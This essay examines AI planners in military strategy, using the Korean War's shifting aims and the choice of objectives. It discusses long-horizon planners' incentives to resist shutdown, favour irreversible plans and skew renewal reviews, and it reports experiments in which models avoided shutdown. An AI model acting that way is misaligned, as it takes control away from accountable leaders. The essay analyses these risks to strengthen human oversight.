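Leaders can use a forecast to judge how likely each plan is to leave a stable country, but not to decide how much a stable country is worth to them. In the earlier examples, somebody had to choose to value a settlement at 300 points. One side in the dispute over military AI holds that a planner without such a number will undermine the settlement by using up troops and time in battle that the settlement needs. The other side holds that ranking political goods is the job of leaders who are accountable for the result.

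### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay make the best-known case for leaving these choices to people. They argue that machine learning has made prediction less expensive, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. By judgment they mean deciding what outcomes are worth. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they call defining the utility function, or objective, the "consummate act of judgment". For an armed force, this means stating what it should achieve and what it must not do. They think AI can help little with this because the answers depend on political preferences and moral values. Denzel similarly holds that a commander has to assert priorities and cannot find them in data.

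The objective can still include the peace. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that a machine can apply one human judgment to many cases when people can define in advance which action suits which conditions. A president could decide that a stable settlement is worth three times as much as a victory, and software could then apply that ratio to a thousand plans. Leaving the settlement out is also a judgment, because it values the settlement at zero, and at that value Fast ranks above Slow.

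Leaders can't foresee every trade-off. Suppose an AI planner finds a quick and stable settlement that keeps a war criminal in office. If nobody has considered that case, the president's ratio doesn't resolve it, and the planner should return the choice to a person. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such cases to be common in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgments difficult, and much rarer in logistics.

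Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that handing command decisions to software separates violence from human moral agency. This objection would remain even if the software had a perfect objective. It applies less to a planner that only ranks options for a commander than to one that issues orders.

### Korea, September 1950

Leaders also change their aims during a war. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the UN Security Council called on the North to withdraw behind the 38th parallel, the line between the two states. In mid-July General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, told two visiting generals that he meant to destroy the North Korean army, not just drive it back, and might need to occupy the whole country. According to the US Army history reproduced in Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, President Harry Truman's closest advisers expected the front to settle along the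 parallel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called that view unrealistic.

The government's policy paper left the question open. Its draft, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1950, Korea, Volume VII*, stated that "final decisions cannot be made at this time". It would let MacArthur cross the parallel to destroy the North's forces if no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered North Korea or threatened to. Occupying the North would need Truman's explicit approval. On 11 September, Truman approved the final version, which General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called a "masterpiece of obfuscation".

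Four days later American marines landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and by 26 September UN forces had retaken Seoul. The next day the Joint Chiefs ordered MacArthur to destroy North Korea's armed forces and authorized him to cross the parallel. Defense Secretary George Marshall then told him to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically". On 7 October the UN General Assembly called for "all appropriate steps" to ensure stability throughout Korea. Korean War Online says Washington read this as support for operations in the North. China entered the war that autumn and drove the UN forces back south. CFR Education's *Korean War in 1950 (UNSC)* quotes the historian Warren Cohen, who writes that the administration gave in to "the temptation to expand war aims".

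In *Inchon's Real Story*, Pasquarette (2025) argues that the Inchon landing became an end in itself and decided the war's aim. Few officials had expected it to succeed, so few had considered what to do if it did. But the aim had begun to change before the landing. War on the Rocks dates the change to 9 September, and *Re-examining the Truman Administration's Decision to Cross the 38th Parallel* (2025) argues that officials had reached a consensus even earlier. Pasquarette also quotes the policy paper as placing operations north of the parallel "beyond the accomplishment of this mission", but in the draft that phrase covers only operations that go further than defeating the invaders, such as unifying Korea by force. Inchon probably turned a conditional option into an order. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said "There's no stopping MacArthur now", and the landing probably made the conditions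 harder to enforce.

An AI planner with the objective of June 1950 would have halted at the parallel and assigned no value to going further, whatever Truman had decided. Given what followed, halting might have been the better course, but a government cannot rely on its software to depart from its decisions only when they are wrong. A planner that inferred the aim from its leaders' latest messages would have had the opposite problem. Truman said on 1 September that Koreans had a right to be "free, independent, and united", and the messages became bolder after Inchon. The planner could have treated congratulatory messages as instructions and adopted unification as its aim.

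The order of 27 September set a better example by allowing ground operations in the North only if China had not entered, announced that it would enter or threatened to. In early October China's premier, Zhou Enlai, sent a warning through India's ambassador, which American officials discounted. A planner that treated the condition as a fixed limit would have stopped and checked whether it was still met. To guard against drift, a staff could allow only a named official to change the planner's aim, in writing, and keep every condition in force until that official lifts it.

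### What a planner does with a vague aim

Truman's advisers had reasons to be vague. They did not know what the Soviet Union or China would do, and in Pasquarette's view a clear public aim might have angered either one or ruled out gains that victory could bring. The administration was also divided over mobilization and the defence budget. State Department records show that officials at one meeting in 1950 agreed to announce what they ultimately wished for in Korea "while leaving open the question of our war aims".

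Some motives are awkward to state. A historian interviewed for The Defense Post's *Why America’s limited conflicts become ‘forever wars’* (2019) says that President Lyndon Johnson acted partly because he feared that doing otherwise would damage his domestic agenda. Vagueness can also help end a war. Foreign Affairs' *The Ambiguity Spiral in Iran* (2026) notes that it can let both sides claim victory, but concludes that the United States would do better to be clearer about its objectives in Iran.

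A planner has to turn a vague aim into a score somehow. Suppose its instructions call for "a secure and stable Korea". This could mean restoring the old border or unifying the country, and the planner scores two plans under each reading:

| Plan | Score if the aim is the old border | Score if the aim is unification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the parallel | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Advance to the Chinese border | 60 | 80 | 70 |

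The planner recommends the advance if it assigns the two readings equal probability, and it recommends halting only if it assigns the limited reading a probability above 62.5 percent. Whether the army invades the North then depends on a program's guess about what the president meant, and a language model may make that guess without including it in its output.

The planner should instead present both plans, state which reading of the aim each depends on, and leave the choice to the president. Leaders who are vague in public for diplomatic reasons can still give their staff a precise aim in secret. If they are vague because they disagree, no instruction to the staff will help. In that case, the only operations the planner can safely recommend are those that serve both readings, such as retaking Seoul.

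### A planner with a reason to avoid interruption

A clear aim with a long horizon creates a different danger. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that a highly capable agent that plans over a long period has an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer plans that it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. An AI planner that seeks a stable country in five years fits this definition, though the paper's argument applies only to systems capable of escaping human control.

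A planner has more to gain from preventing its own shutdown when its score depends on distant outcomes. Suppose a settlement is worth 300 points after 60 months, there is a 1 percent chance each month that leaders will shut the planner down, and the planner predicts no settlement if they do. Its chance of running for all 60 months is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. Preventing a shutdown would add up to 136 points to its expected score, more than the 100 points for winning the war. A planner scored only on a victory two months away would gain just 2 points.

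Discounting has the same effect as a short horizon. With the earlier discount factor of 0.95 per month, the settlement is worth 14 points today and preventing interruptions adds only 6. Making the planner patient enough to value the peace therefore also gives it a stronger reason to avoid being stopped. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result for an agent with no built-in aversion to gaining power at people's expense. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to intervene as a hindrance to any goal that takes time, but acknowledges that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size or how an agent will respond to it.

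Even without disabling an off switch, a program that only writes plans could favour plans that later leaders would find hard to reverse, such as those that commit the reserves early or make an ally dependent on continued fighting. These plans would score higher because they were less likely to be interrupted. Human planners do this too, but a program might find more ways to do it, and the staff might mistake the result for ordinary boldness.

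Cohen doubts that tests would reveal the problem in a very capable system, because an agent that recognized a test could behave well until its release. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the rule once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

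### Replies to the safety argument

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an agent with an incentive to do something won't necessarily do it, because it can have other goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, a planner that values a settlement may still accept an order to stop if it also respects its government's authority.

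An order to stop can also change the planner's probability estimates. Suppose it estimates a 0.5 chance of a settlement worth 300 points and a 0.1 chance of a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value of continuing is 150 − 100 = 50 points, while stopping is worth zero. If the planner treats the order as evidence that the chance of disaster is 0.3, the expected value of continuing falls to 150 − 300 = −150 points, and it stops. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses similar reasoning against theorems that predict resistance to shutdown.

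The reply works less well for war than for Thorstad's extreme case, in which an agent is about to cause an existential catastrophe and people urgently tell it to stop. A government may end a war because voters elected a new president or because it no longer cares enough about the disputed province. Such an order contains no new information about the danger. A planner would have to obey because the government has the right to change its mind, even if the planner's forecast of victory is correct.

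Experiments give some support to both sides. In a study that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Even when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2 percent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to shut down eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

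Thorstad notes that this was a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and that most of the models gave little cause for concern. The models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. An armed force can learn more from the effect of clear instructions, because orders in war are often unclear, late or contradictory. If 500 independent agents each had a 2 percent chance of ignoring an order to stop, about ten would carry on.

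Some designs try to remove an agent's incentive to delay its own shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) proposes training agents to be useful but neutral about when they shut down. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. In a grid game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, a neutral agent chooses at random between the short and long games, even if the long one offers far more coins. A planner trained this way might be indifferent between running for two months and for a year, even if only the longer campaign could secure the peace.

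Cohen describes a different design, an agent that works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. A staff could approximate this by scoring each plan on delivery, before anyone carries it out. The score could still include the settlement if human judges estimated its value, much as they approve each step in MONA. Once the plan was scored, the planner would have nothing to gain from prolonging the war. Cohen concedes that such an agent cannot interact quickly with the world, which would rule it out for directing a battle but matters much less for comparing campaigns.

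### Orders that outlast their purpose

An organization can keep fighting after its government has agreed to stop, even if none of its software resists shutdown. In a hypothetical headquarters, one AI agent tracks enemy missile launchers, another assigns aircraft and a third orders bombs. The government started the war to stop missile attacks, so the agents' shared objective is to keep the enemy to no more than 50 launchers. After six months the two governments agree on a truce that allows 80, but nobody changes the objective. When the enemy repairs its 51st launcher, the agents prepare a strike, and an officer who has approved hundreds of similar ones approves it. The enemy government reasonably concludes that the truce was a trick.

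Every agent in this example obeyed its instructions, and a person made the final decision. The mistake was using the number 50 after the political purpose behind it no longer existed, and nothing in the system recorded that the number depended on that purpose. A large organization might have thousands of such numbers in its target lists, supply contracts and alert rules.

In February 1951, MacArthur still had the authority he had received the previous September to cross the parallel in Korea, although the Chinese army had since forced his troops out of the North. According to Korean War Online, Acheson asked Marshall on 23 February to consider revising the order because other UN members were worried about a return to North Korea. An American commander had already said that he would not cross in force without new instructions from Washington, even if he could. He understood that a valid order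 might no longer express what his government wanted. Software that follows the written order would need an explicit rule to wait for new instructions in the same situation.

Rewarding progress towards peace could cause a related failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose goal is to shut down but which is also rewarded for steps towards shutdown, so it may stay on to keep collecting the reward. Similarly, a planner that earned points for each month spent preparing to hand over a province would earn more by preparing indefinitely than by handing it over.

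### Authority, review and expiry

The most direct remedy for divided responsibility is to make one official responsible for the settlement and give that person some authority over the forces. In 2003, Jay Garner had that responsibility but no troops, while General Franks wanted to leave "the day after" to others. A settlement official could control the brigades reserved for keeping order, set the value of the settlement in the planner's objective, and object to strikes on targets the future government will need. If the commander disagreed, the president would decide.

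This would slow some decisions, and soldiers have good reason to dislike having two bosses in a battle. The United States tried something similar in South Vietnam, where from 1967 a civilian, Robert Komer, ran the pacification programme as a deputy to the American military commander, with soldiers working under him. His position gave civilian work a place in the chain of command, but the war's other problems were too large for it to fix. An official with authority can ensure that somebody considers the settlement, but cannot make up for an aim that is out of reach.

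Leaders also need to review the aim during the war. Setting political objectives can take a long time because leaders have to reconcile contradictory requirements (NDU Press, 2025). A review every three months would have missed the decision in Korea, where only twelve days separated the landing at Inchon from the order to cross the 38th parallel. Leaders should therefore hold reviews in response to events as well as on set dates, for instance when troops approach a border, the enemy offers terms or the enemy's leader dies. They should also decide some responses in advance, including what to do if an operation succeeds beyond expectations, because delay can be risky. General Charles Bolte, the Army's operations chief, warned on 27 September 1950 that the North Korean army might escape if UN forces paused at the parallel to wait for orders.

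Setting expiry dates for objectives would guard against leaders forgetting to review them. A 90-day limit on MacArthur's authority would have ended it on 26 December, about two months before Acheson asked for a change. An AI planner's objective could also expire unless the president or defense secretary renewed it. Once it expired, the software should stop proposing attacks but continue to help with air defence, medical evacuation and troop protection.

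Giving an objective an expiry date has weaknesses too. An enemy that knows the date may wait for it, and busy officials may renew the objective without reading it. A capable long-term planner would also have a reason to influence the renewal, by presenting results selectively or starting operations that are awkward to abandon. The settlement official should therefore get information from people who do not depend on the planner for it.

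Finally, named people must be able to stop the system at any time without first proving that it has made a mistake. The order has to reach every agent, and staffs should practise giving it, since the shutdown experiments suggest that the wording matters. They also need separate orders for stopping the software and stopping the fighting. Switching off a planner while a division is halfway across a river doesn't produce a ceasefire and may leave the division without supplies. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to attack the human judgment behind AI-enabled forces, including through disinformation, so the system must also be able to authenticate stop orders.

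### The loss of postwar expertise

A settlement official would need staff who know how to pay a police force, reopen courts and judge whether a truce will hold. The United States has lost much of its civilian expertise in this work since the start of 2025. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had managed much of the country's civilian reconstruction work abroad. The Trump administration cancelled most of the agency's programmes, and the State Department took over what remained on 1 July 2025.

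In the spring of 2025, the Trump administration took over the U.S. Institute of Peace, which co-published the MPICE measures of stability, and the institute lost most of its board and staff. A federal judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but in June an appeals court let the administration resume control while the case continued. The State Department renamed the institute after President Trump in December 2025, less than three months before the war with Iran began.

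These losses alone do not explain the missing plan for Iran. In 2003 USAID, the institute and the Army's experts all existed, and their knowledge had little effect on the invasion. But an official with authority over the forces would now have fewer people to call on, and an AI system could only partly make up for the losses. It can summarize what earlier missions learned, but it has no working relationships with police chiefs or judges in the country concerned.

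### What pledges of human control leave open

Governments have begun to promise that people will stay in charge. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

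Such a pledge, if both governments keep it, would help protect the power to stop and would rule out the most extreme version of the AI-run headquarters, in which no officer approves the strike. But it settles only who decides and leaves open which outcomes the plan should favor. A president would satisfy the pledge by personally choosing the Fast plan from a list that showed only the chance of victory and the cost.
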